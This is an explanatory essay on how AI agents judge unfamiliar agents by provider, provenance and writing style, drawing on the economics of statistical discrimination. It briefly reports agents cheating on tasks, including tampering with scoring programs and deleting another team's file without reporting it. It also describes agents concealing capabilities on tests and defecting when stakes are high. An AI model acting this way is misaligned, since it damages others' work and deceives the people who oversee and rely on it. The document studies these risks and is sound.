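# How AI agents decide whether to trust unfamiliar agents: provider, provenance and style as proxies

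## What can an agent know about another agent it has never met?

An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over several steps, using tools and exchanging messages with people or other agents. It plans a step, acts, checks the result and repeats. Companies have mostly used agents internally, for writing code or processing documents, where one organisation picks every component. Agents with different owners have now begun to meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, found that few of the firms consulted in mid-2026 connect agents to one another by design. But customers' agents had started using companies' public services, and since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases for them.

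In an open agent ecosystem, agents from different owners deal with each other and no common operator vouches for them all. An agent there often has to decide whether to rely on a stranger. It may judge the stranger by evidence about that particular agent, or by readily available signs: the company behind the stranger's model, the place that listed it, and the way it writes.

Suppose a purchasing agent for a small importer of industrial pumps needs a supplier's 60-page contract and manual translated from Korean into English before it can place an order. It finds two agents, A and B, that offer specialised technical translation at the same price, and it has dealt with neither. A is listed in a curated catalogue, and its description reads smoothly and mentions a model from a famous company. B is listed in an open directory, and its description is three clumsy lines that name a model from a little-known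 company. The purchasing agent can't tell from these details which of them would translate the liability clause correctly.

Trust here means willingness to rely on another agent (to delegate to it, accept its answer, pay it or share data with it) even though it could fail or cheat. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of the protocols through which agents deal with each other, Hu and Rong (2025) divide the expectation behind trust into competence and willingness, and tie both to a particular task. The distinction matters for the importer because Agent A could be an excellent translator and still pass the supplier's prices to a competitor. Trust is a stance the purchasing agent takes, while trustworthiness is the property of the translator that would justify it, so an agent's trust in a stranger may not match the stranger's trustworthiness.

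### How agents meet

The main common standard for contact between agents is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. In August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts several open standards for agents. The AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is used in production in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms.

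A2A contact begins with an Agent Card, a small structured file in which an operator gives its agent's name, description, organisation, web address, login requirements and skills. The purchasing agent can fetch the translator's card from a fixed address on the translator's web domain, find it in a catalogue, or already have it in its settings. It then sends the translator a message with the Korean document. The translator opens a task with an identifier, reports states such as "working" and "completed", and returns the English text.

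According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), the client gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. The other agent also reports its own state. A translation agent, for example, reports "completed" when it has stopped working, whether the translation is good or bad.

The card's "provider" field can mislead readers because it names the organisation that offers the service. In the literature on language models, and in the rest of this text, the provider is the company or group that developed the underlying model. A small translation firm may well build its agent on someone else's model, and the client will learn which one only if the firm chooses to disclose it or the agent's writing reveals it.

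The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers a related case, in which an agent uses a tool or data source, such as a technical glossary, instead of handing over a whole job. Developers publish these tools on MCP servers, and agents can look them up in open directories. The developers are often agents too. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of these tools in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

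Both protocols specify how two parties communicate, but not whether either should rely on the other. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets operators sign their cards cryptographically and recommends that clients check at least one signature before trusting a card. Without this check, an attacker could copy a respected translator's card and change only the address to which work is sent. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that it hasn't been altered since. Ghumare points out that the client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

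The protocol gives little help with that decision. Skills on a card are names, tags and examples with no agreed meaning, so according to Ghumare, developers still have to use a language model or write a routing table to match jobs to agents. If a language model reads the two translators' cards and picks one, any weight it gives to a famous name or a smooth sentence affects its choice. A catalogue search may apply a group attribute even earlier. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* includes the provider's name among the criteria clients might use to search a catalogue, and such a search can exclude B before any agent has read what B offers.

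### What the purchasing agent can see, and at what price

Self-description is the easiest information to get, since the purchasing agent has already fetched both cards. Hu and Rong see some value in it because it needs no extra infrastructure and covers facts that no outside authority could keep certifying, such as whether the agent has spare capacity this afternoon. But a fraudulent translator can claim expertise in technical Korean in the same words as an honest one. An agent may also overstate its skill without intending to deceive, because language models sometimes fabricate facts, including facts about themselves. Hu and Rong would therefore use such claims only to list candidates for closer vetting.

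Group attributes are almost as easy to check, because they mostly appear on the same card. They include the provider of the model, the provenance of the agent (its operator, website or registry) and its style of writing. An agent that uses one of these in place of evidence about the individual is relying on a coarse proxy, an easily seen attribute that many agents share. If agents on one company's models deliver honest work more often than agents on another's, knowing the company should change the estimated odds of honest work. But it changes them equally for every agent in the group, including a careless translator and a careful one that run on the same model. Style can also mislead, because B's three clumsy lines may be the work of a hurried employee who never touches the translations.

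A similar substitution occurs with data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, discuss a program that fetches a weather report from a named website. Technical means can guarantee that the report came from that site but not that it is accurate, so the reader judges it by the site's reliability, which Allen and colleagues consider a strong proxy in many cases. A translator's statement about its model has no such technical guarantee, and B's operator could type the name of a more famous model. The same survey observes that organisations are not uncommonly suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run.

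Protocol designers leave group membership off their lists of bases for trust between agents. Hu and Rong list six: self-description, third-party credentials, cryptographic proof, collateral that an agent forfeits if it cheats, reputation, and technical limits on what an agent can do. All of these except self-description require somebody to have built something beforehand, but a language model can recognise a company's name without any such setup.

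Reports from other parties are the next easiest evidence to obtain, and they have the large advantage of describing the individual agent. The purchasing agent might consult a reputation system, which collects accounts of past behaviour and turns them into a score (some proposals keep these records on a blockchain). The score is useful only if somebody has used the translator before, reported truthfully, and attached the report to an identity that still refers to the same agent. A new translator has no reports. Hu and Rong add a weakness specific to language models: a third party can manipulate an agent through the text it reads, so an agent with an excellent history may behave badly in the next conversation.

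A direct test provides evidence about the work itself, but it usually takes more money, time and preparation than other methods. The purchasing agent could send both translators a few Korean pages for which it already has a reliable English version, then compare the results. It would have to pay fees, wait for the translations and already have the correct answers. Suppose B makes a serious error on 5% of pages, independently from page to page. A ten-page test would have about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of finding no serious error. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the test would need 59 pages, nearly the length of the document the importer wants translated.

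That calculation also assumes that B treats test pages like real ones, which Reid and colleagues doubt when an agent has something to hide. One success shows that an agent has a capability, but no finite set of trials can rule out one that it has reason to conceal. They also describe a strategy of behaving well through a series of small deals and defecting when the stakes are highest. A translator could handle ten sample pages perfectly and still copy the price list when it arrives. Tests therefore measure competence better than willingness, though a good measure of competence would still help the importer.

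### From one owner to the open internet

How much of this evidence the purchasing agent needs depends on the governance that applies to the unfamiliar agent. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the singular governance tier, one organisation runs every agent. If the importer operated both translators itself, it would have chosen their models, written their instructions and kept their logs. Reid and colleagues call this trust by provenance, meaning direct knowledge of the other party. The translators could still make mistakes, but the importer could inspect them and switch them off.

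Federated governance covers several organisations that accept common rules, which they agree jointly or a platform sets. The report compares it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because both work within an international framework. In the translation case, A and B might sell through a marketplace that checks its members and settles disputes. The importer can no longer inspect the workings of either agent, and the agents' owners may have different interests from its own. Its trust is mediated because it relies on the marketplace to vouch for them.

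Open environments have no such mediator. Trust between the parties is, in the report's terms, either verified or absent, and it is safest to assume that any counterparty might be hostile, however cooperative it looks at first. Early examples come from the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, where agents set up their own contact page for outside agents and entered themselves in public registries. Organisations can also enter this tier unintentionally, for example when an agent inside a marketplace follows a web address from its counterparty and ends up dealing with a service that the marketplace never checked.

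The value of provenance as evidence changes across the tiers. When all the agents have a single owner, knowing where an agent came from means knowing who configured it and being able to inspect it. In an open environment, it may mean knowing only a company name in a text file. An agent that gives provenance the same weight in both settings is relying on a coarse proxy in place of the inspection that was possible under a single owner. Whether language-model agents do this is an empirical question. Reid and colleagues drew on published research and conversations with industry to build a framework for how deployers should think about unfamiliar agents, but they did not run experiments on how agents choose among them.

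### What the two errors cost

The purchasing agent can err by relying on a bad translator or by refusing a good one. Suppose a sound translation is worth $1,000 to the importer, and a bad one, with a misread warranty and leaked prices, would cost it $9,000. If *p* is the probability that a given translator is sound, relying on it pays on average only when 1,000 × *p* exceeds 9,000 × (1 − *p*). This requires *p* to be above 90%, so the agent can lose money on average by relying on an unfamiliar translator that is probably sound.

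The loss from a bad translator is large partly because it is hard to undo. Reid and colleagues stress that once an agent has made a commitment or sent data to another organisation, its owner cannot reverse the step alone and must turn to cooperation, contracts or courts, which are all far slower than agents. Their advice to treat strangers as untrusted mainly reduces the possible loss. If the purchasing agent removes the price pages before sending the document, and a person checks the warranty terms before any order goes out, the possible loss might fall to 1,000 dollars, which would lower the required probability to 50%. The importer could then justify trying one of the translators without having learned anything new about either.

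Refusing to deal with unfamiliar agents also has drawbacks. Reid and colleagues recognise that an agent becomes safer but much less useful as a general assistant when its owner restricts it to a narrow set of actions. A purchasing agent could protect its price list by turning away every stranger, but then it would never get the contract translated. Wrongly refusing an agent is also harder to notice than wrongly trusting one. If the importer hires A and the translation is poor, it may find out when the wrong pumps arrive. But if the purchasing agent passes over B because of an unfamiliar name, the importer has no way of learning that B would have translated the contract well.

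## When does it make sense to judge a stranger by its group?

Since the 1950s, economists have studied a problem much like the importer's. An employer must choose among applicants it knows little about, but it can see each applicant's race or sex at once. Hiring discrimination does far graver harm than the loss of a translation contract, but the reasoning applies to any buyer that sees a group attribute before it has good evidence about the individual.

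### Dislike and belief

The oldest theory explains discrimination by dislike. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalls dropping economists' usual assumption that employers care only about productivity and customers only about the goods. In the 1950s, he instead gave each person a "discrimination coefficient" for how strongly they want to avoid a group. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, an employer with coefficient *d* treats a wage *w* as if it were *w* × (1 + *d*).

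If the purchasing agent had a coefficient of 0.25 against the little-known provider of B's model, it would treat a $400 quote from B as $500. It would then hire A for $450 even if it knew that the two translators were equally good. This is taste-based discrimination. A taste here is any tendency to favour or avoid a group even when the expected quality of the work is equal, and in a language model it need not be a feeling.

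The importer pays $50 for its agent's taste and gets nothing in return. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* presents this cost to the discriminator as a central observation of Becker's model. The cost should let less prejudiced employers drive out the others over time. But Becker thought employees and customers were far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and he saw no reason for competition to remove their tastes unless the market can split efficiently into separate parts. The purchasing agent is a customer, so competition among translators may never correct its taste.

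Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described employers who discriminate without disliking anyone. He compared them to a traveller in a strange town who can eat at the hotel or go out. If the traveller always goes out, he will sometimes miss a better dinner at the hotel. His rule is still rational if it is hard enough to find out about the restaurants and he believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time. In the same way, an employer who can't easily learn about each applicant may practise statistical discrimination, using race or sex as a "proxy for relevant data not sampled".

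Kenneth Arrow reached the same theory independently in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973), published in Ashenfelter and Rees's conference volume *Discrimination in labor markets*. The essay is the theory's other founding text, and economists cite it mainly for the idea that a belief about a group can be self-fulfilling.

### How much weight the group deserves

Phelps gave the theory a formula, which Aigner and Cain restated more simply in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). Let *q* be the true quality of one translator on a scale from 0 to 100. Quality within its group has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The purchasing agent can't see *q*, but it sees a signal *s* = *q* + *u*, such as the score on a one-page test. The error *u* has mean zero and standard deviation τ and is independent of *q*.

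A natural estimate is a weighted average of the group mean and the signal:

expected quality = (1 − λ) × μ + λ × *s*

To find the best weight λ, subtract the true quality from the estimate. The difference is λ*u* − (1 − λ)(*q* − μ). Since *u* and *q* vary independently, its average square is λ²τ² + (1 − λ)²σ². This is smallest when λτ² = (1 − λ)σ², which gives

λ = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If quality and error are both normally distributed, as these economists assume, no other estimate based on the signal has a smaller average squared error. The weight λ is the reliability of the test, which is 1 for a test without error and falls towards 0 as the test gets noisier. The group mean has the remaining weight, 1 − λ.

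Suppose translators on the famous company's model average 80 and those on the little-known company's model average 60. Let σ be 10 in both groups and τ be 20. Then λ = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. If A and B both score 85 on the test page, the estimate for A is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 85 = 81, and for B it is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 85 = 65. The estimates are 16 points apart even though A and B did equally well on the test page, which is the only evidence about them as individuals.

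Suppose both now translate ten pages and average 85. If the errors on the pages are independent, the variance of the average error falls from 400 to 40, and λ rises to 100/140, or about 0.71. The estimates become 83.6 and 77.9, less than 6 points apart. In general, the gap after *n* pages is 80 / (*n* + 4) points. It never reaches zero, and shrinking it to one point takes 76 pages, more than the whole document the importer wants translated.

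Judging a stranger by its group is most defensible when the groups really differ, members of each group are much alike, and evidence about the individual is poor or hard to get. An agent should rely on the group less as it learns more about the individual.

### From an estimate to a yes or a no

An estimate comes in degrees, but the purchasing agent has to act one way or the other. Suppose a bilingual engineer can check a translation for $450 and would catch any serious fault before it does harm. A bad translation that nobody catches costs $9,000, as before. The agent should then rely on a translator without a check if

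chance of failure × loss from failure < cost of checking

With these numbers, a check is worth paying for when the chance of failure is above 450/9,000, or 5%. If the agent puts that chance at 4% for translators on the famous model and 6% for those on the other, the expected losses are $360 and $540. It will accept every translation from the first group unchecked and pay to check every translation from the second, even though its estimates differ by only two percentage points. Because the check adds $450 to the cost of hiring B, an agent choosing between equal quotes would always hire A.

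The cut-off can also lead the agent to treat translators differently while its estimates are converging. Here, a translation counts as a failure if the translator's quality is below 70. After each translator scores 85 on a single test page, the formula implies an 11% chance of failure for A and 71% for B, so the agent checks both. If both keep averaging 85, A falls below the 5% cut-off after four pages and B only after twelve. Between those points, the agent checks only B, even though the two have identical records.

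An agent with less to lose may treat two groups alike even though it still holds different beliefs about them. If the importer limits the loss to $1,000 by removing the price pages, the cut-off rises to 45%, and groups with failure rates of 4% and 6% both pass. An observer who sees only the agent's yes-or-no decisions can't tell how much its beliefs about the groups differ.

### Equal averages, noisier evidence

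Groups can be treated differently even when their average quality is the same. Aigner and Cain objected that Phelps had assumed from the outset that black workers had lower average ability. They instead assumed equal averages and tests that were more reliable for one group than the other. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

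Suppose both groups of translators average 70 with σ = 10, but the purchasing agent can read the test results of A's group better, perhaps because it has seen many texts by the famous model and few by the other. Let τ be 10 for A's group and 20 for B's, so that λ is 0.5 for A's group and 0.2 for B's. A score of 90 then gives an estimate of 80 for A and 74 for B, while a score of 50 gives 60 for A and 66 for B. The agent gives less weight to both good and bad results from B's group because it can't read them as well. Over the whole range of scores these differences cancel out, so both groups have the same average estimate.

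The differences stop cancelling when the agent hires only above a cut-off. Aigner and Cain show this with a model they trace to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. If the agent requires an estimate of at least 75, A needs a test score of 80 and B needs 95. About 24% of A's group and 13% of B's will pass, although 31% of each group is good enough. A low cut-off favours B's group instead. At 65, the pass rates are 76% for A's group and 87% for B's, because a bad score on a noisy test does little to lower the estimate of a B translator.

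Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, call the two situations "cherry-picking" and "lemon-dropping" markets. In a cherry-picking market, the buyer would turn down an average member of the group and accepts only those who stand out. High stakes make a buyer more selective in this way. The importer needed 90% confidence before it could trust a translator with its price list, so a translator whose good work is hard to recognize is at a disadvantage even if its group is as good as any other.

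Risk aversion adds to the disadvantage. After one test page, the remaining variance around the estimate is 50 for A and 80 for B, and a cautious buyer may discount the estimate to allow for it. Aigner and Cain doubted that this discount would be large in labour markets, because big firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, less cautious employers would bid for the undervalued workers, and a large discount would make it profitable to develop a better test for them. The argument about tests also applies to translation agents, but someone has to pay for the better test before the discount disappears.

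### Accurate on average and unfair to the individual

This example assumes that the earlier group means, 80 for A's group and 60 for B's, are correct. A translator in B's group with a true quality of 85 will average 85 on tests, but after one page the estimate of its quality will be 65 on average, which is 20 points too low. For an equally good translator in A's group, the average estimate will be 81, only 4 points too low. For a translator in B's group with a true quality of 40, it will be 56, which is 16 points too high. The errors sum to zero across each group.

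Economists disagree about whether to call this discrimination. Aigner and Cain held that economic discrimination between groups exists only if average pay doesn't match average productivity, and here it matches. They argued that equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the group with the higher mean, because its members are more productive at any given score. Phelps, like Bohren and colleagues, used the word to mean treating people with the same score differently. By that definition, the purchasing agent discriminates against B even if all its figures are right.

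Whichever definition we choose, the excellent translator in the weaker group loses work because of other agents' mistakes, and the undeserved work that goes to a careless translator in the same group does not compensate it. Aigner and Cain themselves called the inequality between equally able people "profoundly disturbing", though they expected it to shrink as employers learn more. Phelps ended his paper by insisting that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". With translation agents, the victim may be the small firm that operates B. An accurate group average can justify the purchasing agent's estimate as the best available from one page of evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent treated the firm fairly.

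### How good a proxy is the provider?

The formula needs a group mean and a measure of how much members differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, has some figures by provider on whether agents cheat on their tasks, which matters to any client. The tests bear on trustworthiness because they measure how agents behave, but they don't measure how agents judge one another.

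*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the cheating rates that Gray Swan measured for 20 models. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

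| Model | Provider | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates for the two Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also says that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. For those two companies, the provider's name helps predict a model's conduct on this test.

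Knowing the provider is much less informative for Google. Suppose half the translators on Google models run on Gemini 4 Neon, which has a cheating rate of 8.0%, and half on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a rate of 62.8%. If the purchasing agent can see only the provider, its best estimate for any of them is the average, 35.4%. Although that is correct for the group as a whole, it is off by 27.4 percentage points for every translator in it. The estimate makes a translator on Neon look more than four times as likely to cheat as it is, and one on Flash look much safer than it is.

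The error can change the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating is as common on translations as on the test and costs the importer $9,000 each time, while a check costs $1,000. With Neon's own rate, the expected loss is $720, so the agent can skip the check. With the pooled rate it is $3,186, so the agent has reason to check every translator on Neon because Flash cheats. Choosing by provider can also make the agent too trusting. The pooled Google rate is lower than Grok's 50.9%, so an agent that compares the two will prefer a Google model, and half the time it will get Flash, which cheats more than Grok.

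The standard deviation within this two-model group, σ, is large, at 27.4 points. If a test had an error τ of 20 points, λ would be about 0.65, compared with 0.2 in the translation example, so the purchasing agent should give even one such test more weight than the provider's average.

The name of the exact model would be a better guide than the provider, if the translator discloses it truthfully. But the rates in the table come from Gray Swan's test, and cheating varies with the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute's cybersecurity tests covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that did best in Gray Swan's test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to get around the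 rules and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. This figure doesn't contradict Gray Swan's, because it is for an older model on a different kind of task, but it shows that a low rate for a provider's newest models on ordinary tasks may not extend to its other models and uses.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which the client usually can't see. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The average cheating rate fell from 33.0% without any warning to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, though four models cheated more under such instructions. Two translation firms that build on the same model can therefore run agents that behave quite differently.

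The same agent can also behave differently depending on which agents are around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. That gap of 42 percentage points compares with a gap of about 55 between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gray Swan's test. A purchasing agent that knew B's exact model would still not know what B had recently seen other agents do.

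### Mistaken beliefs, and how to tell the three kinds apart

The analysis so far assumes that the purchasing agent's figures are right. Aigner and Cain defended the same assumption for employers. They argued that an employer who overrates a group will overpay its members and lose business to competitors who judge better. They dismissed attempts to interpret statistical discrimination as a theory of employers' mistakes.

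Bohren and colleagues treat mistaken beliefs about a group as a third case, which they call inaccurate statistical discrimination. These beliefs can come from stereotypes or from a lack of information. They go uncorrected when decisions bring little feedback, and the purchasing agent gets none about the translators it rejects. A belief may also be out of date, so an agent that learned about Google models from Gemini 3.8 Flash would misjudge a translator running on Gemini 4 Neon.

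Economists paid little attention to this possibility. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. While 61.9% discussed whether the cause was taste or belief, only 6.7% examined whether the beliefs were accurate.

The neglect matters because all three kinds can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the test is better, with σ and τ both 10, so that λ is one half, and the purchasing agent demands a score of 70 from A and 90 from B. It may believe that the groups average 80 and 60, and require the same expected quality, 75, of both. Or it may believe that both groups average 80, and require an expected quality of 75 from A but 85 from B. In the first case the agent acts on belief, and the required scores are the same even if it is wrong about B's group. In the second it acts on taste. A correspondence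 audit, which presents identical cases that differ only in the group label, would find the 20-point difference but not its cause.

Better evidence about the individuals makes it possible to tell taste from belief. If the purchasing agent sees an average over ten test pages instead of one, an agent that acts on belief should demand 74.5 from A and 76.5 from B. Its gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, and would approach zero with more evidence. An agent that acts on taste should demand 74.5 and 85.5, and its gap will never fall below the 10 points of extra quality it requires from B. Bohren and colleagues add that the extra evidence has to be of the same kind, such as more test pages. If the agent instead receives a certificate on top of a test page, it may believe that certificates are worth more in one group than in the other, and it is again unclear whether taste or belief causes the gap.

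This comparison doesn't show whether a belief about a group is accurate, because a mistaken belief also loses influence as evidence about the individual accumulates. To test accuracy, an experimenter needs the true group averages and either a record of what the decision-maker believes or a way to tell it those averages. An agent with accurate beliefs has no reason to change its decisions when it learns the true averages. An agent with mistaken beliefs should move towards the treatment that those averages support. An agent that acts on taste should keep making the same decisions, even if it had justified them with claims about quality.

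Bohren and colleagues tried the method on people. Some participants answered a set of questions as "workers". Others, as "employers", saw 20 worker profiles and named the highest wage they would pay each person. The profiles listed country, gender and age among trivia such as favourite drinks, but not the workers' scores. Employers offered less to women than to men, and less to Americans than to Indians, although Americans and Indians had done equally well. A researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that employers disliked Americans. But when asked, employers predicted that Americans would do much worse than Indians, and this mistake explained most of the gap in offers. After accounting for it, employers showed, if anything, a slight dislike of Indians.

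The employers then learned the true averages and made offers for ten more profiles. Their offers moved in the direction that would correct their mistakes, which was not always towards equal treatment. Women had scored further below men than the employers believed, so an accurate belief would justify a wider pay gap between men and women than the mistaken one had.

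## How can a mistaken or unfair belief about a group sustain itself?

The employers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment corrected their mistakes because someone told them the true averages. A purchasing agent in an open ecosystem usually has to learn about a group by dealing with its members, so its choices about whom to deal with limit what it can learn. Those choices can also change how the group behaves. Economists have identified several ways a harmful belief can persist under these conditions, including one in which the belief is accurate.

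### Beliefs that make themselves true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed Arrow's idea of a self-fulfilling belief. In their model, employers decide which workers to place in a demanding job. An employer sees a worker's group and a noisy test result, but not whether the worker is qualified. Workers become qualified through effort, such as studying hard at school, which they make only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Employers require a higher score from a group if they think few of its members are qualified. If the higher requirement makes effort less worthwhile, fewer members become qualified, and the employers turn out to be right.

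In the translation market, the developers who build agents on other companies' models correspond to the workers. Each developer decides whether to take care, for example by testing its agent and protecting clients' data. A purchasing agent runs a check that careful agents pass 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. It relies on an agent only if it is at least 80% sure the agent is careful.

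Suppose the purchasing agent believes that 60% of the agents on the famous company's model are careful. Out of 100 such agents, it expects 54 careful and 12 careless ones to pass. An agent that passes is therefore careful with a probability of 82% (54/66), and earns trust. If the purchasing agent believes that only 30% of the agents on the little-known model are careful, it expects 27 careful and 21 careless ones out of 100 to pass. An agent that passes is then careful with a probability of only 56% (27/48), and doesn't earn trust.

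Now suppose that the two groups of developers are identical. In each group, 30% can take care at no cost, another 30% can do it for $500 per client, and the rest would need to spend more than $600. A client's trust is worth $1,000 to a developer. Taking care raises the chance of passing by 60 percentage points, so it is worth $600 if a pass earns trust and nothing if it doesn't. On the famous model, the developers who can take care for $500 do so, and 60% of agents are careful. On the little-known model they don't, and the share is 30%. Both beliefs are correct, and they alone cause the difference between the groups.

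The purchasing agent already believes the true averages, so telling it what they are would change nothing here. It would be wrong only if it concluded that developers on the little-known model were worse to begin with. The careful 30% of those developers lose all their work, and clients are worse off too. Coate and Loury show that both sides of the market do better under the more favourable belief.

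A small change in belief doesn't break the loop. A pass triples the odds that an agent is careful, and purchasing agents require odds of at least 4 to 1 before they trust it, so the prior odds must be at least 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. If purchasing agents came to believe that half of the little-known group was careful, they would still refuse its agents, and its developers would still have no reason to change. The pass rate would stay at 48%, which is what a group with 30% careful agents produces.

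A single client can't break it either. Coate and Loury point out that workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's standards hardly affect their effort. In this example, a developer for whom care costs $500 will take it only if at least five in six clients reward a pass.

If most clients changed together, several approaches would work. They could limit the possible loss, as the importer did by removing the price pages, so that a pass at 56% would be enough. Or they could run three independent checks. An agent from the little-known group that passed all three would have a 92% chance of being careful. Taking care would raise a developer's chance of passing all three from 3% to 73%, so developers for whom care costs $500 would now take it. Once 60% of the group was careful, clients could go back to one check.

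A quota is riskier. Suppose a marketplace requires purchasing agents to accept the same share of agents from each group. On the famous model, 66% of agents pass the test, but only 48% do on the little-known one, so a purchasing agent could comply by also accepting about 35% of the little-known group's failures. With these numbers, that is cheaper than turning away agents on the famous model only if the little-known group makes up less than about one in 42 translators. If purchasing agents did accept those failures, taking care would raise the chance of acceptance for a developer in the little-known group by only 39 percentage points. That is worth $392, which is less than taking care costs. These developers would still be careless, and the low opinion of them would still be correct. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. They also find that a quota can remove the stereotype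 under some conditions, such as when the test reveals relatively little about effort.

They generally prefer to pay the disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting good jobs, since this rewards effort whatever standard employers set. But a bonus has no effect when employers accept nobody from the group, as with the little-known developers here.

Experiments with people confirm that the effects of a temporary policy can fade. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) had participants play firms and workers, induced statistical discrimination, and then paid firms to hire from the disadvantaged group. The subsidies almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but few of the benefits remained after the subsidies ended.

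For AI agents, the loop is still theoretical. Nobody has observed developers taking less care because other companies' agents distrusted the model they built on. Developers would first have to notice the distrust, which may be difficult when a client picks someone else without saying why.

### Bad luck that nobody corrects

A false belief can also survive because it stops the judge from collecting evidence. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown odds. Each play can win money and gives the gambler information about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far (exploitation) may never find out that another is better, but trying the others (exploration) can cost money.

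Suppose both groups of translators really deliver sound work 90% of the time, and the purchasing agent keeps hiring from a group as long as at least 80% of the translations it bought from that group were sound. It has bought 100 translations from the famous group, 90 of them sound, so one more failure would lower that record only to 89%. It has bought none from the little-known group, so a failure in any of the first four jobs would bring that group's record to 75% or less, and the agent would stop hiring from it. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

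Once the agent stops buying from the group, its record of the group never changes. If the first four translations are all sound, the agent overrates the group at 100%, but it keeps hiring, and its estimate falls towards the true rate of 90%. The agent therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates, even though it started without any bias.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) analyses this in a whole hiring market. In each round, a firm sees candidates from two equally skilled groups, hires the one with the highest predicted skill, and shares the result with all later firms. Firms estimate separately for each group how a candidate's characteristics relate to skill, so an unlucky start with one group distorts predictions only for that group.

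If one candidate from each group turns up in every round, the market tends to recover. Sometimes the candidate from the favoured group looks weak enough that a firm hires the other one, and everybody learns from the result. The total loss from wrong choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The outcome is worse when one minority candidate competes with many from the majority, because at least one of the many usually looks good. Komiyama and Noda prove that the minority then has a substantial chance of "perpetual underestimation", in which no firm ever hires from it again after the initial sample. The total loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In the simplest version of the model, with 1,000 rounds, ten majority candidates for each minority candidate are enough to produce this result. A provider whose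 model runs only a few translators would be at a similar disadvantage even if clients had no prior opinion of it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of this literature, calls such lasting underestimation a "learning trap".

Language models have shown a related tendency in a game designed for people. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models filled jobs such as doctor and janitor over 40 rounds. In each round, the model chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, and then learned whether its hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. A score measured how far the model confined each group to particular classes of job, from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete confinement. Random assignment scored 0.25, human players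 0.84, and the leading models of the time 1.39 on average. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors.

This is evidence that models generalise about groups from a few chance outcomes, but it doesn't show that they would shun a group even when doing so worsened their results, because repeating an earlier success worked as well in this game as any other choice. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, the models explored more and segregated the groups less. The applicants were also imaginary people, so the game didn't test trust between agents. Nobody has yet observed deployed agents perpetually underestimating a provider.

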